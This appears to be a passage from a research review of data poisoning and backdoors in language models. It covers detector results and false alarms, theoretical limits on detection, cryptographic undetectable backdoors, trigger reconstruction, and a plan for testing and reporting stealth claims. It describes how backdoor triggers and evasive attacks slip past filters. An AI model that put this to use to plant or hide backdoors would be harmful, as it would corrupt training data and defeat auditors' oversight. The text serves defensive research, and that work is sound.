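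The simplest method, a look-up, inserted each of about 24,000 random tokens and the real trigger into about 150 requests, then ranked them by how often the unwanted behaviour appeared. The real trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17. Methods that search for a trigger by following the model's gradients never found it. Instead they found jailbreaks, which are strings that make a model comply with harmful requests whether or not it has a backdoor.

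These rankings show that a trigger often stands out once a defender has thought to test it, but they don't measure how often a real search would find it. Hughes and colleagues put the trigger on the list themselves and inserted every candidate at the position used in training. A defender could find a single-token trigger such as "pls" by trying every token in the vocabulary, but couldn't try every phrase.

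Some backdoors may have escaped detection because they rarely worked, rather than because they were stealthy. The strongest backdoor for general negativity succeeded in only 5% of cases on the 7-billion-parameter model and 8% on the largest model, so its trigger had almost no effect to detect.

In other cases, false detections made the trigger hard to identify. On one model trained to label text as safe or unsafe, the real trigger ranked first, but 97% of random tokens changed the label, so the ranking didn't help identify it. On a model trained to refuse harmful requests, the real trigger ranked 345th. Hughes and colleagues argue that a model is suspicious simply because so many strings can manipulate it. But the defender in their setup has no trusted model for comparison and so wouldn't know how easily a clean version could be manipulated.

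To separate backdoors from jailbreaks, the researchers measure how strongly small changes to the input alter the influence of the model's weights on the behaviour. They call this σ₁ and calculate, for each candidate c,

ρ(c) = σ₁ with the candidate / σ₁ without it.

If σ₁ is 10 for a request that the model refuses and 2 when the candidate trigger is added, the ratio ρ is 0.2. A low ratio suggests that the candidate bypasses the usual refusal mechanism. According to the paper, removing candidates with a ratio above 0.80 eliminates most false triggers and keeps nearly all the real ones.

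There is little evidence for this step. The description of the method gives a cutoff of 0.70, not 0.80, and the paper reports no detection or false-alarm rate for either cutoff. The chart used to support the claim also averages the real triggers for each model size, which could hide individual triggers that the cutoff would remove.

Defenders may be able to find a backdoor without knowing its exact trigger. One set of models learned to respond to phrases related to Joe Biden, and in one of them, mentions of Donald Trump or Barack Obama also activated the backdoor in up to 97% of cases. An auditor could find such a backdoor by testing the names of other well-known politicians. By contrast, the researchers describe their attack on one named person as invisible to token searches unless the defender already suspects the target.

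On TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, the backdoored models also scored up to 10 percentage points higher or lower than a clean model with the same fine-tuning. Hughes and colleagues suggest that defenders could monitor this score, but their defender doesn't have such a clean model to compare against.

### Which results can be compared

Draganov and colleagues and Hughes and colleagues both found that fixed triggers are much easier to find than planted preferences. Word counts and judges found every "BadMagick" example, and the look-up often ranked a single-token trigger first. The filters missed nearly all the poison without a trigger. The two studies are not fully independent, because Draganov is an author of both.

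These results also support Improta's conclusion that false alarms are a serious problem. The uninformed filters, Semgrep and spectral signatures flagged about 4% to 10% of clean data, and direct questions raised an alarm in up to 30% of audits of an unpoisoned model. An auditor would need to know these rates before acting on an alarm.

Both Draganov and Improta found that spectral signatures and activation clustering did poorly on poison without a trigger. Their agreement is weak evidence, because neither study showed that its versions of these detectors could find a known attack in the same setting.

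Semgrep's detection rate of about 60% is not comparable to the informed judge's 1.4% to 5.8%. Semgrep can detect a security flaw in a single example if it has a rule for the pattern, but an answer that mentions tea is harmless on its own. Semgrep's higher rate shows that insecure code is easier to recognize, not that static analysis is a better filter for poisoned text in general.

The F1 scores can't be ranked either. If Furukawa and Oprea tested CVDD at their default poisoning rate, its score of 0.378 is about ten times what flagging everything would get, while activation clustering's 0.40 is only 1.2 times what flagging everything would get in its own test. Neither score is comparable to the 14 of 28 in *ToxScreen*, which counts how often a trigger already on the list came first, not how many poisoned models a defender would find.

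## What a paper may claim from its tests

Detection rates from different studies are often hard to compare, but in every study the gap between a detector's detection rate and its false-alarm rate can't exceed the statistical distance between the poisoned and the clean data. A wide gap therefore proves that the poisoned and clean data differ, but finding no gap proves very little, because another detector might do better.

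### The limit on any detector

Let P be the distribution of clean examples and Q the distribution of poisoned ones. The total variation distance between them is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to the same event A:

TV(P, Q) = max |Q(A) − P(A)|.

It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap at all. If A is the set of examples that a detector flags, then Q(A) is its detection rate and P(A) is its false-alarm rate, so

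detection rate − false-alarm rate ≤ TV(P, Q).

In Improta's test with 240 insecure programs, Semgrep flagged 62% of the poisoned examples and 4% of the clean ones, so the distance between poisoned and clean data is at least 0.58, ignoring sampling error. The uninformed word-frequency filter that Draganov and colleagues ran flagged at most 5.1% of the poison and 3.6% of the clean data, which is consistent with a distance of 0.015 but also with a distance of 1. The filter probably missed a usable difference, because a classifier trained on labelled poison stopped the attack on one of the same datasets.

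Sadasivan and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, prove a similar limit for AUROC. They were studying text written by language models, but the theorem holds for any two distributions:

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2.

At a distance of 0.2, no detector can have an AUROC above 0.68. If a detector reaches an AUROC of 0.95, the distance must be at least 0.68. If it finds 90% of the poison with 1% false alarms, the distance must be at least 0.89.

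Even a proven difference may be unrelated to how the attack works. If a language model wrote the poisoned examples and people wrote the clean ones, a detector may only be detecting the model's style. Researchers can check this by having the same model rewrite some clean examples and running the detector on those.

### One example or five thousand

The distance depends on what the detector examines. Suppose a phrase occurs in 1% of clean examples and 2% of poisoned ones, and the two groups don't otherwise differ. The distance between single examples is then 0.01. A detector that flags the phrase misses 98% of poisoned examples, and even if half of all examples were poisoned, a third of its alarms would be false.

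Suppose a contractor delivers 5,000 examples that are either all clean or all poisoned. In a clean batch, about 50 examples would contain the phrase, with a standard deviation of √(5,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about 7. In a poisoned batch, about 100 would contain it, which is seven standard deviations more. The developer could confidently reject the poisoned batch even though no single example in it looks suspicious.

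This calculation assumes that the developer knows the clean rate. If the developer estimates it from another 5,000 clean examples, both counts are uncertain, and the gap shrinks to about four standard deviations. Among 100,000 phrases, a few might differ by that much by chance.

The test also needs a batch that is mostly poisoned. If only 1% of the 5,000 examples were poisoned, the expected count would be 50.5 instead of 50. The developer would need about 50 million examples with the same share poisoned to reach seven standard deviations again. Sorting the data by contributor or source before the test can therefore matter more than the choice of detector.

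*On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues, 2023) shows that if the distributions of single examples from two sources differ at all, the distance between the distributions of large collections from those sources approaches 1 exponentially fast as the collections grow. But the best possible detector compares how probable a collection is under each distribution, so it has to know both, and a defender rarely knows the distribution of poisoned examples.

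With few poisoned examples, even that knowledge may not be enough. Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, consider a detector that sees N examples and has to decide whether the dataset is clean or contains a share γ of poison. If both cases are equally likely, then

probability of error ≥ 1/2 − (γN / 2) × TV(P, Q).

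With ten poisoned examples on average and a distance of 0.01, the detector is wrong at least 45% of the time. With 100 poisoned examples, this lower bound on the error rate falls to zero and no longer rules out a perfect detector. The Guatemala poems are much easier to detect, because almost no clean example resembles them and their distance from the clean data is close to 1.

### What the theorems assume

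Pichler and colleagues also ask whether a single detector could work against every attack. They require only that P and Q be at least 1 − β apart. Their detector sees the whole training set and knows the clean distribution exactly, but it doesn't know the attack. If there are infinitely many possible examples, they prove, no such detector can guarantee better results than guessing. If there are |X| possible examples, keeping the probability of error at or below α requires

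N ≥ (ln 2α)/2 + √((ln 2α)²/4 + (β|X| − 1) ln(1/(2α))).

Knowing the clean data isn't enough, as a small example shows. Suppose clean examples are numbers drawn evenly from 1 to 1,000,000, and the attacker draws only from a secret list of 1,000 of them. The distance between the two distributions is 0.999, and anyone with the list would recognize the poison almost at once. Without the list, every number looks ordinary until some repeat. For an error of 10%, the formula requires at least 39 examples, which is about when repeats become likely. For CIFAR-10 images, with the same α and β, it requires more than 10³⁶⁹⁷.

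The theorem proves that for each detector, there is some combination of clean data and attack that defeats it, but not that a single attack evades every detector. The attack also doesn't have to be useful, because the secret list doesn't have to change what a model learns. Pichler and colleagues stress that detection can still work in specific cases, and conclude that every detector has to assume something about the attack. Khaddaj and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with their hats and tennis balls.

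Esfandiari, MacPhee and colleagues (2025), in *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks*, seem to claim the opposite. They prove that if a poisoning attack is effective, it can be detected, even if the attacker has unlimited computing power. Their test needs a data source that was clean at some point, and it assumes that the order of the clean examples carries no information. On CIFAR photographs, its miss rate was 0.5 percentage points lower than a leading detector's, and its false-alarm rate was 0.2 points lower. On traffic signs, it missed slightly more poison than that detector but raised slightly fewer false alarms.

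The two results don't necessarily conflict. Esfandiari and colleagues consider only attacks that work, whereas in the impossibility theorem any sufficiently different data counts as an attack. They also describe their guarantee as a "probability better than pure guessing", which could mean being right 51% of the time. A developer would need to know how far above 50% the guarantee is for a particular dataset.

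The cryptographic results instead assume limited computing power. In one construction by Goldwasser and colleagues, a dishonest trainer follows the normal training procedure on unaltered data but draws the random numbers so that they contain a hidden pattern. Anyone who knows the pattern can reverse any classification with a small change to the input. Finding the pattern is at least as hard as solving certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions), and cryptographers believe no feasible algorithm can solve those problems.

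The tampered numbers differ statistically from untampered ones, so a detector with enough samples and unlimited computing power could tell them apart. But a large statistical distance doesn't guarantee that any practical detector will find the difference. This proof covers simple networks with one hidden layer. The digital-signature check by Goldwasser and colleagues works for any model, but its proof covers only black-box detectors, so someone who examines the weights might notice the check.

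### Reconstructing the trigger rule

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that when a trigger rule enters training only through the labels of the poisoned examples, the attacker can't be the only one able to work it out. If poisoned data could install a rule that only the attacker can work out, defenders could only block known triggers one at a time.

The attacker has a set of inputs labelled "trigger" or "not a trigger" and a training procedure that turns them into a backdoored model. If the model responds correctly to new inputs, the procedure has learned the trigger rule from the labels. A defender with as many labelled inputs as the attacker can run the same procedure and learn the rule too. The attacker can't use this method to install a rule that is too hard to learn.

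Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In each test, the attacker and the defender fine-tuned copies of the same model on the same number of examples, including 10,000 triggers. The table shows how accurately each side's model then told new triggers from other inputs; chance is 50%.

| Trigger rule | Attacker's model | Defender's model |
|---|---|---|
| One secret position in a list of 16 numbers holds a high value | 86% to 94% | 85% to 93% |
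| A secret weighted sum of all 16 numbers falls in a certain range | 50% to 51% | 48% to 51% |
| Sentence structure | 86% | 84% |
| Writing style | 79% | 80% |
| Several trigger words | 90% | 88% |

The attackers' models could learn only the first of the two secret number rules. On the second, they classified 82% to 87% of their training examples correctly but learned nothing that worked on new ones. This result shows that ordinary fine-tuning fails to learn the second rule. It doesn't show that the rule is impossible to compute, because a list of 16 numbers is too short for real cryptographic security.

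The last three rules come from attacks designed to evade particular detectors, and the sentence-structure attack got past ONION. Kaneko's result doesn't contradict that, because reconstructing a rule is a different task from detecting a backdoor. Someone with thousands of labelled triggers already knows there is a backdoor. Conversely, a word count can reveal that a dataset is poisoned without showing exactly which inputs activate the backdoor.

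Obtaining the labelled triggers may be the hardest part. In another experiment, the backdoor activated only when an input contained all of k chosen strings. The defender used Piccolo, a method that searches a model for likely triggers, and labelled inputs by watching how the model responded. This worked in every run up to k = 8, though it usually took more examples than a defender with perfect labels would need. At k = 10, most runs failed even with 10,000 examples.

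Kaneko also assumes that the training inputs resemble the inputs that later activate the backdoor. The theorem therefore doesn't cover attacks such as Narcissus, which use a weaker trigger in training than in use, or attacks that optimize the training inputs for a secret rule.

### A scale of claims

A paper that calls an attack "stealthy" could be making any of the claims below. Each claim needs its own evidence, and the paper should make the strongest one its evidence supports.

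| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| Designed to avoid detector D | A description of the design and of what the attacker knows |
| Small footprint in inputs, features or weights | Measurements in the named place, compared with clean data or models, for an attack that works |
| Missed by detector D in this setting | Detection and false-alarm rates, several independent poison sets, and a positive control |
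| Missed by several kinds of detector | The same for each detector, including kinds the attack was not designed to evade and at least one that examines the whole dataset |
| Missed by detectors designed for this attack | A test in which the defender knows the method, followed by retraining |
| Statistically close to clean data | A proof that limits the total variation distance for the unit tested |
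| Provably indistinguishable under stated assumptions | A formal definition, the detector's access and computing power, the assumptions, and a proof |

Tests alone can't establish either of the last two claims, no matter how many detectors fail. The cryptographic result shows that the last claim can be true even if the one before it is false.

Other properties don't belong on this scale. Kaneko sorts earlier work by how the backdoor enters the model, what the defender can see and which property the researchers claim. These properties include persistence (the backdoor survives further training) and unelicitability (a defender can't make the model show the planted behaviour). A persistent backdoor can be easy to detect, and an unelicitable one might still leave traces in the weights.

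### What to report

Tajalli and colleagues propose a reporting template for attacks on image classifiers:

- **Setting:** the threat model, the poisoning rate, accuracy on clean inputs and the attack success rate.
- **Inputs:** a pixel distance and a measure of how different the images look to people.
- **Features:** a measure of how well poisoned and clean examples separate overall, and one that treats each original class separately if the poison forms several clumps.
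- **Weights:** how strongly parts of the network react to the trigger and how much they influence the output, if the researchers have access to the weights.

To support a broad claim of stealth, they recommend using at least one measure from each place, and they ask authors making a narrower claim to say which place it refers to. Their software stores the random seed, the attack's settings and a list of the poisoned examples, so that other researchers can recompute the results or add new measures.

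The template would work for text with some changes, such as replacing pixel distances with perplexity and phrase counts. It covers footprints but not detector tests. For each detector, researchers should add the version and settings, how they chose the threshold, both error rates with their uncertainty, the number of independent poison sets, and the result on the positive control. If they ran no detector, they could write "none" there, which would be more informative than calling the attack "stealthy".

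### A plan for 90 training runs

Suppose researchers test a new attack on a fine-tuning set of 10,000 examples, 100 of them poisoned. They build five poison sets, each with a different trigger or planted phrase, and choose three detectors that look for different things. At least one detector should count features across the whole dataset, because a phrase found in 1% of clean examples and in all 100 poisoned ones would appear in about 199 examples instead of the expected 100, a gap of ten standard deviations.

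They train models under five conditions: no filter, each of the three detectors, and random removal. Random removal deletes as many examples as the detector that removed the most. With three random seeds for each combination, that makes

5 poison sets × 5 conditions × 3 seeds = 75 training runs.

Another 15 runs use a clean dataset under the same five conditions, with three seeds each. They show how often an unpoisoned model produces the target behaviour and how much each filter worsens the model's performance on normal tasks.

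The researchers set each threshold on separate clean examples so that the detector flags about 1% of them. A detector that finds 90 of the 100 poisoned examples would then remove about 189 examples in total and leave ten poisoned ones. A useless detector would remove about 100 examples, one of them poisoned, and leave 99 poisoned ones. A detector that needs features from a trained model can use those from the unfiltered models.

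The positive control doesn't require retraining, because the researchers only need to know whether the detector flags the known attack. A text filter can run on the control data directly, but a feature-based detector needs one extra model for each control set. The total of 90 doesn't include these extra models.

The three seeds show how much results vary by chance between training runs, and they don't count as three attacks. The researchers should average over them, then compare the filter with random removal on each of the five poison sets. If the filter worked no better than random removal, the attack would do worse after filtering on all five sets only about 3% of the time (1 in 32).

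Even if a detector misses the poison in all five sets, it could still catch it in as many as 45% of such sets, at 95% confidence. Filtering usually takes far less compute than training, so the researchers could run the text filters on 29 sets and train models on only five. A detector that missed the poison in all 29 would probably catch it in no more than about 10% of such sets.

With a smaller budget, the researchers should reduce the number of seeds before the number of poison sets. They could keep all five sets and train with one seed under three conditions: no filter, random removal and the detector with the highest detection rate. That takes 15 runs, plus three on clean data. They should still report both error rates and the positive control for all three detectors.

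With the smaller plan, researchers can detect only large effects. For one attack tested by Li and colleagues, success rates varied between runs with a standard deviation of 22 percentage points. With that much variation, an average over five runs has a standard error of about 10 points, compared with about 6 points for 15 runs. Researchers who can't retrain any models after filtering still need at least the five models trained on unfiltered data to show that the attack works. They can then report whether the detectors missed the poison, but not whether filtering would have stopped the attack.

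### The claim each outcome permits

The researchers should write down the permitted claims before running the tests, so that a surprising result doesn't tempt them to change the standard.

| Outcome | Permitted claim |
|---|---|
| The attack fails without a filter | The attack does not work in this setting. Low detection rates say nothing about stealth. |
| A detector misses both the attack and the positive control | None about this detector. |
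| A detector finds the control but flags the new poison no more often than clean data, and the attack survives filtering | "Detector D missed this attack in all five poison sets", with the 45% limit. |
| All three detectors find the control and miss the new poison | "Three named detectors missed this attack." |
| One detector finds the poison and two miss it | "Detectable by D1, missed by D2 and D3." |
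| A detector finds much of the poison, but the attack still succeeds after retraining | "Detectable, but filtering with D at this threshold does not stop the attack." |
| The attack fails after filtering and still succeeds after random removal | "Filtering with D stops this attack in this setting." |
| The attack fails after random removal too | "The attack is sensitive to the loss of a few examples." The detector gets no credit. |
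| A detector finds little of the poison, but the attack weakens more than after random removal | None yet. The detector may have found the examples that matter most, or the difference may be chance, so the test needs more runs. |

None of these outcomes justifies calling the attack "undetectable". To claim more than the table allows, the researchers would have to describe the attack to someone else and let that person design a detector for it.

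### What to withhold after a successful evasion

Publishing an attack that evades a detector warns the people who rely on that detector, but it can also help attackers. Researchers can release some of the work and withhold the rest. The error rates, the detector's settings, the threat model and a general description of the attack let readers judge the claim, and they are much less useful to an attacker than a program that generates new poisoned data.

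Whether to publish the poisoned datasets is a harder decision. Other researchers need them to test new detectors, and without them nobody outside the original team could refute the stealth claim. A reasonable compromise is to publish datasets with a harmless planted behaviour, such as mentioning Guatemala, along with the matching clean data and a list of the poisoned examples. The original team could hold back the program that produces new examples, any instructions they refined by checking outputs against a detector, and all datasets with a harmful planted behaviour.

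This compromise makes fair testing harder, because a fair test needs many independent poison sets, and a detector developed on a few published ones may only learn their peculiarities. The original researchers can reduce this problem by giving the program to other research groups on request or by producing new test sets for them. If they do neither, they should make a weaker claim, since other groups can't check the stronger one.

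Whether anyone depends on the detector also matters. Tajalli and colleagues released backdoored models and poisoned images, but the attacks they used were already public and their datasets were standard research collections. If a new attack gets past a filter that companies use on real training data, the researchers should tell the filter's developers first and agree on a publication date with them. Keeping the weakness secret permanently is a poor substitute for fixing it, because someone else may find it.

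Publicly released datasets of poisoned examples can also end up in training data by accident. Souly and colleagues needed only 250 documents to plant a backdoor, and such a dataset may contain more than that. Researchers can distribute the examples in an encrypted archive, with the password in the instructions, so that web scrapers don't collect them.
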